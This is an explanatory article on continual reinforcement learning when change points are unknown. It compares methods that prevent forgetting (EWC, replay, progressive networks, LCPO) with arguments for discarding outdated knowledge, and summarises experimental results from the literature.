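# Continual reinforcement learning with unknown change points: when preventing forgetting hurts adaptation

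## The problem: an agent that must keep learning in a changing environment

Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep learning for as long as they operate in a changing environment. In most working systems, engineers instead train a policy, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". They accept that a frozen policy is sometimes enough, as with a checkers program that has solved the game, but argue that an agent that still receives rewards in a world too large for it to master should keep learning from them.

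Nobody tells such an agent when its environment changes. What it learned before a change may help it afterwards, mislead it, or just take up space. Researchers disagree about how hard the agent should try to keep that knowledge.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) gives the example of a controller at a traffic junction. The state is how full each lane is, and the action is how long the light stays green. The reward might be the number of cars that get through.

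The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and the transition dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$, meaning the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

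$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The value function $V_\pi$ gives the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 fifteen steps ahead is worth 0.86 now.

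Many agents learn values by nudging an old estimate towards new experience. In temporal-difference learning the update after each step is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Proofs that reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the optimal values assume, as Padakandla points out, that $r$ and $p$ do not vary over time. The update rule shows what happens when they do. Suppose a state ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and its reward falls from 10 to 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate still stands at about 3.5 after ten more visits. That leftover is a small case of stale knowledge: stored data, value estimates or network weights that were right before a change and are wrong after it.

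Methods also differ in which data they can learn from. On-policy methods use only data that the current policy has produced. Behdin and colleagues describe one on-policy system, Cursor Tab, which completes code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Each policy update makes earlier user data unfit for computing the next update, so the developers deploy the new policy and collect new data every hour and a half to two hours.

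Off-policy methods can learn from data that other policies produced, including the agent's own earlier policies. They store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and sample from it to train. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this reuse lets the agent learn with fewer interactions with its environment.

Replay buffers can hold data from much older policies. In one configuration examined in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a buffer of one million transitions holds data from a policy 250,000 gradient updates old, and performance rose consistently with the buffer's capacity. Keeping old data is reasonable in a fixed environment, because a transition still accurately records how the environment responds, whichever policy produced it. After a change point (the time step or episode at which rewards or dynamics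 switch), the same transition may reflect rewards or dynamics that no longer apply. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) therefore argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* that on-policy methods extend in principle to changing environments, while off-policy methods that replay past experience do not extend as readily.

### Why networks forget

The problem described so far is that agents remember too much. The neural networks that deep reinforcement learning uses for policies and value functions also forget too much.

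A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. When training moves from one task to another, gradient descent adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the new task, and nothing keeps them near the values that suited the old one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, since many small adjustments might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less under similar conditions. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved instead of presented one task at a time, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

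In reinforcement learning, the data never arrive well mixed. *Continual Learning* (2023) explains that even in a fixed environment, each improvement in the policy can lead the agent into new parts of that environment and so change the data it sees. A changing environment shifts the data further. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush in turn. If each update improves the policy only for current traffic, the many updates made at lunchtime can damage the agent's rush-hour driving, which it needs again a few hours later.

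Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, measured the effect on a simulated six-legged crawler that alternated between normal operation and crippled legs every 500 time steps. A version that kept taking gradient steps on the latest data walked worse in its second and third periods of normal operation than in its first. More recently, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an on-policy agent, an off-policy agent and one that learns a model of its environment on four successive parking scenarios to find out whether some classes of algorithm resist forgetting better than others.

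Making the weights harder to change is the obvious way to reduce forgetting, but it often makes new learning slower or poorer. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability is an agent's ability to keep up its performance on earlier tasks and plasticity is its ability to learn new ones. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that an agent should care about the past and the present in proportion to how well each represents the future. For the taxi, that favours keeping the rush-hour policy. But an agent seldom knows its future, so it has to rely on what it expects. Khetarpal and colleagues also doubt that a good continual learner must do well on everything it once knew, just as an adult who played tennis as a child and then stopped need not still play well.

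### Kinds of change

What the right expectations are depends on the kind of change. One difference lies in what changes:

- **Rewards.** The operator of a delivery robot starts to penalise energy use, so the best route is no longer the fastest.
- **Dynamics.** Actions have new effects. The small legged robot in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) loses a leg, and its old motor commands no longer move it as they did.
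- **Observations.** A camera lens clouds over. The world is as it was, but the agent sees it differently.

Khetarpal and colleagues allow even the sets of states and actions to change. Much of the theory is narrower. Padakandla and *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) both keep states and actions fixed and let only rewards and dynamics vary.

Changes also differ in pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a quick equipment failure as an example of sudden change. An environment that stays fixed between sudden changes is piecewise-stationary. Drift is gradual and may happen at every step, as when friction in a robot's joint slowly rises. Khetarpal and colleagues describe one form of gradual change by limiting its speed, so that no component of the environment may change by more than $C|t-t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$, for some constant $C$.

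Changes also differ in whether the old conditions return. If a technician repairs the robot's damaged leg, the old way of walking is right again, so the change is recurring. Bearing wear is non-recurring because a worn bearing does not become smooth again. Recurrence is independent of pace. Seasonal demand drifts and comes back, while a leg can break in an instant and stay broken. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) treats recurring conditions and one-way degradation as different memory problems, since stale evidence becomes useful again only if the old conditions return. An agent can check whether new conditions resemble some it has met before, but not whether the conditions it is leaving will come back, so it has to decide whether to protect its knowledge of them without knowing if it will need that knowledge again.

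Finally, the learner may or may not be told when the environment changes. A task boundary is a change point that the learner is told about, or that its training procedure relies on. Van de Ven and colleagues note that some continual-learning methods need task boundaries because that is when they update a memory buffer or replace a stored copy of the network. When the change point is unknown, these methods have no signal for when to make those updates.

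### The formal problem

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, state the version of the problem with abrupt, unannounced change. An agent interacts with a sequence of Markov decision processes $M_1, \dots, M_K$, which may differ in their states, dynamics and rewards. Writing $C_0$ for the start and $C_K$ for the end, the environment at time $t$ is

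$$M_k \quad \text{for} \quad C_{k-1} \le t < C_k$$

The agent does not know the switch points $C_1, \dots, C_{K-1}$. The processes can come in any order, and the time spent in each, $C_k - C_{k-1}$, is not fixed in advance and cannot be assumed. The goal is to maximise long-run cumulative reward, which Liu and colleagues split into finding the change points accurately and adapting quickly after them. Their objective assigns one policy to each *detected* segment. The number of detected segments can differ from $K$, because the agent may miss a change and use one policy for two processes, or raise a false alarm and split one process between two policies.

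Liu and colleagues describe each $M_k$ as distinct. Read strictly, this means that no environment in the sequence ever returns, so memory of an old one can help only to the extent that a later one resembles it. A looser reading requires only that each process differ from its neighbours, which would also allow the crawler's alternation between sound and crippled legs.

To score an agent in such a sequence, theorists commonly use dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to an agent that always follows the policy that is best at that moment. Gerogiannis and colleagues define it over $T$ episodes as

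$$\text{DynReg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,V^{*}_{t}(x_t) - V^{\pi}_{t}(x_t)\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the starting state of episode $t$. The first term is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve in that episode, under the rewards and dynamics at that time. The second is the expected total reward of the agent's own policy. Suppose the best policy always earns 10 per episode, and after a change the agent earns 4 per episode for twenty episodes before it matches the best policy. That change adds 120 to the agent's dynamic regret.

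The sum has no term for performance on past tasks, so an agent that could still perform perfectly in the old environment gets no credit for it unless that environment returns within the $T$ episodes. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a tradition that instead defines success as performance over the entire history of tasks.

### The objection to preventing forgetting

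One of Liu and colleagues' two complaints about earlier approaches is that they divide experience into tasks at change points that must be known in advance, although unpredictable changes often come with no ready indicator. This criticism applies to methods that depend on task boundaries, but not to the whole field. Nagabandi and colleagues did not give their crawler task boundaries, and their method still recognised old conditions and recalled the models that fitted them.

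The other complaint is about the purpose of retention methods, which aim to preserve performance on earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues write that continual learning typically concentrates on preventing catastrophic forgetting, yet "remembering the knowledge from previous tasks may not contribute to the current adaptation". They think this is especially likely in practical environments where tasks do not recur in cycles.

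The objection is modest as worded. It is a remark in the paper's introduction, not an experimental result, and knowledge that contributes nothing may also do no harm. Showing that preventing forgetting *hurts* would require evidence that protected weights or stale data slow the learning of what is true now. The objection also doesn't apply to the taxi, because its rush hours recur.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) considers it unlikely that any single continual-learning algorithm will perform well in all environments. Researchers have taken four broad positions on how an agent should use its past experience. Some would preserve earlier skills by restricting changes to the network or rehearsing stored data. Others would keep outdated knowledge from building up by giving less weight to older data or restarting the learner at intervals. Advocates of meta-reinforcement learning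 would train the agent on many tasks beforehand so that it needs little experience to adjust to a new one. And some, including Liu and colleagues with their algorithm BADA, would have the agent watch for changes and respond when it detects one.

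## The case for protecting old knowledge

Retaining old knowledge saves an agent from having to learn the same thing twice. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a Mars rover with ageing parts on varied terrain. If the rover returns to ground it has crossed before, it should not have to relearn how to cross it. Relearning takes time, and a mistake in the process could end the mission.

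An agent also cannot conclude from a task's absence that the task is gone for good. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that real tasks may switch unpredictably and without labels, and that any one of them may not recur for a long time. An agent can ignore a skill it turns out not to need, but it must relearn from scratch a needed skill that it has overwritten. It is therefore better to keep the skill, provided that doing so has few drawbacks.

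Coursey and colleagues turn the aim into a constraint. For every task $\kappa$ the agent has already trained on, its current policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon$$

where $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the agent found for that task and $\epsilon$ is the loss it may tolerate. Unlike dynamic regret, this counts an old skill whether or not the agent ever uses it again.

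Supporters of retention still want agents to learn new tasks quickly. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) sets two goals: an agent should perform well immediately when an old situation returns, and keeping old skills should not slow the learning of new ones. The methods below differ in how they try to meet both goals and in how much information they need about when the task changed.

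### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows learning on the weights that were most important for earlier tasks. A large network can usually solve a task with many weight settings, so some solution to a new task B probably lies near the one already found for task A. EWC keeps the search close to task A's solution.

When training on A ends, the algorithm stores the weights $\theta^*_A$ and estimates the importance $F_i$ of each one. During training on B it then minimises

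$$J(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The second pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring with stiffness $F_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. For a policy, Coursey and colleagues estimate it from $N$ states and actions sampled at the end of task A:

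$$F_i \approx \frac{g_{1,i}^2 + g_{2,i}^2 + \dots + g_{N,i}^2}{N}$$

where $g_{n,i}$ is the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(a_n|s_n)$ with respect to the weight $\theta_i$, at the stored weights $\theta^*_A$.

A weight's $F_i$ is large if a small change in that weight would greatly alter the probabilities of the agent's actions. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if $F_i = 10$, but only 0.0125 if $F_i = 0.1$.

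Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. They use what the network learned from A as a prior over its weights, approximated by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$ and narrowest for the most important weights. The data from B then update that prior. The derivation assumes that the data from A are still valid evidence, so EWC is designed to find weights that suit both A and B. This is the right goal if A may return. If B has permanently replaced A, the penalty pulls the weights towards a solution that is no longer needed, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$ and $F_i$.

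Standard EWC needs task boundaries to determine when to store $\theta^*_A$ and estimate $F_i$. A variant, online EWC, can replace the stored values with running averages updated at every step. These averages need a decay rate, and Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, found no single rate that worked well across the patterns of change they tried on a simulated pendulum.

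Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order. Penalizing changes to every weight equally gave the first task some protection but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC protected the first task and still let the network learn the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it makes the network slightly less efficient at learning new tasks.

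The reinforcement-learning test used ten Atari games per run, drawn from nineteen that a standard agent could learn to play at human level. The agent played one game at a time for long stretches, in random order, and returned to games several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better), for a maximum total of 10. The agent learned to play several games with EWC but never more than one at a time without it, so its total without EWC stayed below 1. The total scores with and without EWC began to separate when games that EWC had protected returned, so the experiment shows the value of retention when earlier tasks return.

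The agent was not told which game it was playing. A separate recogniser kept a statistical model of each game's screen images and added a new model when no existing one fitted. Giving the agent the true game labels improved its score only modestly. However, Atari games look very different from one another, and the recogniser modelled only the current image. It would have missed a change in rewards or dynamics that left the screen looking the same.

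EWC also scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues traced part of the gap to the importance estimates. When they perturbed the weights in directions that should have been harmless according to the Fisher matrix, the score still fell.

### Rehearsing old experience

Rolnick and colleagues rehearse old data instead of constraining the weights. Their method, CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, new experience replaces stored items at random so that the buffer always holds a uniform sample of everything so far. An early task's share of the buffer therefore shrinks but does not disappear, whereas always replacing the oldest data first would eventually remove the task entirely.

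Half of each training batch is new experience and half comes from the buffer. An older policy chose the replayed actions, so CLEAR reweights them by how likely the current policy would be to choose them, and caps the weights to keep learning stable. It also adds behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. Here the model to imitate is the agent's own past self:

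$$L_{\text{clone}} = \sum_a \mu(a|h_s)\,\big[\log \mu(a|h_s) - \log \pi_\theta(a|h_s)\big]$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the old policy that produced the data, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, and $h_s$ is the network's internal state at time $s$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two policies agree. A second term measures how far the current value estimates are from the old ones.

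CLEAR does not use any information about tasks, so it needs no task boundaries. It assumes that the agent's old behaviour is still worth imitating in the situations where it was recorded, which stops being true if those situations now require different actions.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in simulated 3D mazes, cycling through them repeatedly, so every task returned. They compared CLEAR with ordinary sequential training, a separate network for each task, and one network trained on all three tasks at once. The scores below are averages over all of training, including any periods of forgetting.

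| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks simultaneously | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| Sequential, no protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Sequential, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR recovered most of the performance lost in sequential training. To test whether learning slows as the replay buffer fills, Rolnick and colleagues introduced a fourth task at different points in the cycle. When half the training data was new, the agent performed equally well on this task whenever it was introduced. When all the data was replayed, the agent did worse the later the task appeared, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer. New data protected the agent's ability to learn, at least on tasks that did not contradict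 one another.

CLEAR also beat EWC by a clear margin on a sequence of Atari games. In the same comparison, an agent with no protection forgot badly but regained its old performance quickly when a game returned, and on some games it earned more total reward than the agent with EWC. The return of old tasks therefore does not guarantee that a given retention method will increase total reward.

Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that preventing forgetting could lower an agent's performance if the available actions changed during training, because replay, cloning or weight protection could hold the agent to its old choices. They suggest that such cases may need algorithms that forget selectively.

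### Freezing old parts and adding new ones

A network cannot overwrite weights that training is not allowed to touch. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train one network, called a column, on the first task and then freeze it. For each later task they add a new column with random weights and feed it the features of all the older columns. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

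$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where $h$ stands for the outputs of a layer, $f$ is a simple non-linear function, $W$ holds the new column's own weights and $U$ the weights on its connections to older columns. Training changes only $W$ and $U$. Forgetting is impossible by design, and the new column can reuse old features or learn to ignore them.

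This approach depends on task boundaries more than EWC does. The system needs information about when to add a column and, later, about which task it faces so that it can pick the right column. The network also grows with every task. Pan and colleagues count this growth as a failure of scalability, which they consider a requirement for continual reinforcement learning alongside stability and plasticity. An agent with unlimited resources could store all its data and train a separate model for each task.

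Old features can also get in the way. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes how a new column that must take in features from every earlier task, related or not, can learn more slowly or end up worse than a network trained on the new task alone. It proposes a learned gate on each connection and smaller connections that carry less information. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) instead limit growth by using only two columns, one to learn the current task and one to store old skills. After each task, they train the second column to reproduce what the first has learned while protecting what the second already holds.

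### Training on everything at once

Researchers often judge these methods by how close they come to multi-task training, in which one network learns from all the tasks simultaneously. The examples are interleaved, so no task overwrites another. Rolnick and colleagues treat their runs that train on the tasks separately or simultaneously as upper bounds on the performance of any agent that learns the tasks in sequence.

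Nolle and colleagues tested the idea on their parking agents by drawing one of the four scenarios at random for each episode. Over 2 million steps, each scenario received about as much training as it would have had alone. The agents succeeded about as often as agents trained on a single scenario, so lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting here either.

Multi-task training needs no task boundaries, but it does need access to every task from the start, which is harder to get. It is an upper bound only for an agent that has to do well on all of them. Rolnick and colleagues mention that learning to drive on the left may be difficult while also learning to drive on the right. If a country switched sides permanently and the agent could not tell from its observations which rule applied, a network trained on both rules would have to compromise between them, and an agent trained only on the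 new rule would do better.

### Anchoring old behaviour without task labels

Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), from Hamadanian and colleagues, tries to protect old knowledge only for situations other than the present one. It applies where the agent can observe the cause of the change, which they call the context, such as the wind acting on a robot or the workload arriving at a computer system. The context may change in any way, abruptly or gradually, but the agent's actions must not affect it.

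A three-by-three grid whose centre square sometimes holds a trap illustrates the case for protecting old knowledge. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting the trap, so the best route scores −3 through an empty centre and −5 around an active trap. The agent can see whether the trap is active. An ordinary on-policy agent learned the short route, forgot it while the trap was active, and needed about 2,000 rounds of training to recover it after the trap went away. An agent that kept a table with a separate row for each combination of position and context forgot nothing, because updating one row does not change the others.

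LCPO imitates this property of the table in a neural network. At each update it takes the latest batch of experience $B_r$ and searches its store of past experience $B_a$ for situations whose context differs from the current one by more than a set threshold. Writing $W(B_a, B_r)$ for those situations, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta; B_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\big(\theta_0, \theta;\, W(B_a,B_r)\big) \le c_{\text{anchor}}$$

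Minimizing the loss $\mathcal{L}$ encourages high return and some exploration in the current context. The constraint limits how far the new weights $\theta$ may change the policy of the current weights $\theta_0$ in the other contexts. LCPO anchors the agent to its present policy there rather than to its past actions, which it may have taken before it learned to act well.

In one task, agents had to limit delays from slow machines in a computing cluster with real workloads. On the first workload, the best version of LCPO had a delay score of 1,048 (lower is better), compared with 1,701 for the best of the other online methods and 2,711 for online EWC. An "oracle" with unlimited access to all conditions during training scored 984. On the second workload, LCPO scored 586 and a simple on-policy agent scored 604, a difference well within the margin of error.

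Of the methods in this group, LCPO best addresses the concern that protection slows adaptation, because it leaves the policy free to change in the current context. It needs neither task labels nor change points. But if a robot lost a leg and had no sensor to detect the loss, LCPO would have no context to compare and could not tell old walking data from new.

### Evidence from 2026

Coursey and colleagues tested retention on simulated robots that lose limbs and get them back. A two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" each went through eight periods of a million steps each, alternating between intact and damaged bodies, so every condition returned. The agents were given the time of each change. The researchers added EWC or replay to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy algorithm, and ran each version five times. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward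 between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, relative to the range of rewards.

| Method | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah forgetting | Ant reward | Ant forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 3,282 | 0.022 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 3,645 | 0.008 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | out of memory | out of memory |

These conditions should favour retention, yet EWC made no difference to forgetting on the half-cheetah. Replay reduced forgetting but also cut the reward by three quarters, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to old experience interfering with learning the current task. Replay is poorly suited to on-policy algorithms, so this result is weaker evidence about replay in general. On the ant, reward was higher with EWC, but the difference was about as large as the spread between runs.

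Their experiments also bear on the rover's problem of costly mistakes. A robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer without tipping a mug of coffee, then repeat the sequence. An algorithm designed for safety but not for retention tipped the mug more when the button task began, and again when that task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed. A version of EWC that also subtracted a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward avoided these spikes. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the other algorithm, so it may have been safer partly because it did less.

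Nolle and colleagues trained parking agents for 500,000 steps on each of four layouts, from perpendicular to parallel spaces, and never repeated a layout. The on-policy agent (again PPO) and the model-based agent forgot how to park in the first layout soon after the first switch. The off-policy agent's replay buffer held a million transitions, so data from the first layout began to drop out at step 1 million. That agent kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million.

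Adding EWC to the on-policy agent helped little. Without it, performance on earlier layouts fell by an average of 0.904 between the end of training on each layout and the end of the sequence. The best EWC setting reduced the fall to 0.764. The strongest penalty also halved the agent's success on layouts it had not yet trained on, from 0.062 to 0.031. Nolle and colleagues suggest that strong penalties make new tasks harder to learn, but this score measures performance before training on a layout, not how fast the agent learns it.

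### Does forgetting less help with new tasks?

Even if old tasks never recur, retention would be useful if it made later learning easier. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, argue that it does. Forward transfer is the benefit that earlier learning brings to later tasks. Researchers usually measure it by how well an agent learns the next task while its retention method is still restricting its updates. Chen and colleagues object that this measure confuses the quality of what the network has kept with how much the restrictions hinder new learning.

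They therefore measured retention and transfer separately, using image classification. After each task, they froze the network's features, trained a temporary classifier on a few examples per class from the next task, and recorded its accuracy. They then discarded the classifier and resumed normal training. Networks that had forgotten less generally did better. On a benchmark of twenty tasks with five classes each, the rank correlation between retention and transfer was about 0.9 for networks that started from random weights. On another benchmark, it was only 0.3 to 0.4. Networks that forgot less also had more varied features that separated the classes more cleanly, which may explain the advantage.

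The correlation does not show that retention caused the transfer. The two methods that tended to forget least and transfer best also trained on all the data from earlier tasks, and that wider range of data could have produced both results. The test also does not measure how much an agent's restrictions hinder it in learning a new task, which matters in deployment because the agent has to learn with them in place. Chen and colleagues accept that a trade-off appears when researchers measure learning under those restrictions, and they cite a robotics study in which many methods reduced forgetting but worsened forward transfer.

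It is doubtful that the result carries over to reinforcement learning. In nearly the same test on Atari games, Rusu and colleagues kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only its output layer on a new game. The average score during training was 41% of what a network trained from scratch achieved. Choosing actions in a different game may require features that telling images apart does not.

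Progressive networks, which combine frozen features with a new trainable column, did much better, at 132%. Retained features can therefore help an agent when it also has enough free weights to learn with. But finetuning, which starts from the old weights and lets training overwrite all of them, reached 133% on the same Atari games. Progressive networks did better than finetuning on variants of Pong, by 209% to 181%. They also had a much higher average in 3D mazes, but that lead came from a few cases, and the medians were 115% and 112%. On the Atari games, at least, an agent could benefit from earlier learning without keeping the ability to play the earlier game.

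## The case for discarding what is out of date

An agent that will never meet an old task again gains nothing from being able to do it. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) base a general account of continual learning on this observation in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the field uses many separate measures, such as accuracy on earlier tasks and speed of relearning, without settling how much each one matters. They propose replacing these measures with the single objective of maximizing an agent's long-run average reward under limited computation.

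### Average reward under limited computation

In symbols, the agent should maximise

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\right]}{T}$$

while staying within a fixed budget of computation at each time step. The limit inferior covers cases where the average never settles, by taking the lowest level to which it keeps returning.

Old knowledge matters here only for the reward it will bring later, so forgetting information that never recurs is not "catastrophic". Even forgetting something that does recur may reduce reward only slightly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and quickly relearns it at the start of a year-long project. An agent can also gain by learning which information tends to recur. For example, questions about ice cream return every summer, whereas interest in an elected official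 fades after they leave office.

The limit on computation is essential to the argument. With unlimited computation and memory, an agent could store every observation and retrain from scratch after each new one, and would have no reason to forget anything. A limited agent has to choose, and Kumar and colleagues define forgetting with that choice in mind. Let $U_s$ be everything the agent has stored at time $s$ and $O_s$ its newest observation. For prediction problems, under some simplifying assumptions, the long-run error that comes from limited memory is

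$$\underbrace{I(\text{future};\,U_{s-1}\,|\,U_s, O_s)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{I(\text{future};\,O_s\,|\,U_s)}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

where $I(A;B|C)$ is the information that $B$ gives about $A$ beyond what $C$ already gives. The first term measures what the agent knew about the future one step ago and can no longer recover. The second measures useful news that it failed to take in. Losing a fact that has no bearing on the future adds nothing to either term.

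Kumar and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, the same kind of task that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used for EWC. They also shuffled the labels, so that learning one task would help little with the next. One task came back every other turn and the rest appeared only once. They trained two networks on equal parts of new and replayed data, one with a buffer of a million examples and the other with a buffer of 1,000. The network with the small buffer soon forgot the tasks that never returned, while the other remembered them. Their average accuracy was about the same, so forgetting those tasks neither helped nor hurt in this test.

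Remembering lowered accuracy when the network was very small. In a second comparison, one network kept everything and another wiped its weights and buffer after each task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, wiping lowered accuracy because relearning took up too much of the available time. When tasks lasted 20,000 steps, wiping only slightly lowered the accuracy of a network with 1,000 units per hidden layer. Kumar and colleagues then cut the layers to 100, 25 and 10 units, and wiping became the better choice as the network shrank. At 10 units, the network that kept everything grew less accurate over time. Wiping both restores plasticity and frees capacity, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits. The wipes also coincided with the switches between tasks, and an agent that doesn't know the change points could not time them this way.

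Average reward is computed over an infinite run, so no finite stretch affects it. An agent that acts badly for its first 10,000 steps and well afterwards gets the same score as one that acts well from the start. Kumar and colleagues accept this, but point out that slow learning does lower the average if the environment keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues worry that long-run averages can hide meaningful differences between agents when some failures are irreversible.

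### Tracking in a world too big to learn

The case for never settling on a final answer predates this framework. A converging algorithm shrinks its step size towards zero until its estimates stop moving, while a tracking algorithm keeps adjusting to recent experience. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even when the environment never changes. They demonstrated this on a small example called the Black and White problem and then on computer Go.

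Kumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a similar example, in which an agent has to predict the next bit in a stream of zeros and ones. Suppose each bit has a 20% chance of differing from the last. Zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, so an agent that always makes the same prediction is right half the time. An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest bit and predict that it will repeat, which is right 80% of the time. The rules that generate the stream are fixed, but the most useful information to remember changes from step to step.

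One could also describe "repeat the last bit" as a fixed policy that uses memory. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that whether the best agent ever stops learning depends on the set of policies available to it. Tracking therefore helps most when an agent is too limited to represent one policy that covers everything it will encounter.

According to the big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024), agents are often limited in just this way. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*: the world is bigger than the agent, which may lack the capacity to learn the fixed optimal solution and should instead keep updating an approximate one. Kumar and colleagues had modelled this with an explicit cap on the information an agent can hold. Lewandowski and colleagues doubt that such caps capture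 the idea well, and instead treat the agent as part of the environment, which necessarily has more capacity than anything inside it.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting design problem as taking in, keeping and ejecting the right information. The hypothesis gives a limited agent a reason to eject something, but doesn't identify what. The taxi's rush-hour policy, for example, may still be worth more than whatever would replace it. Capacity is also not always scarce. When Nolle and colleagues trained their parking agents on all four layouts together, a single network could handle all of them.

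Behdin and colleagues use the hypothesis to argue against freezing deployed policies. After deployment, an agent's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people revise its goals, and situations arise that its training didn't cover. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, for instance, each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver, which changes the matches available next. In 2021, Lyft introduced a matching system that learns online, which brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year. With frequent updates, Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer code suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

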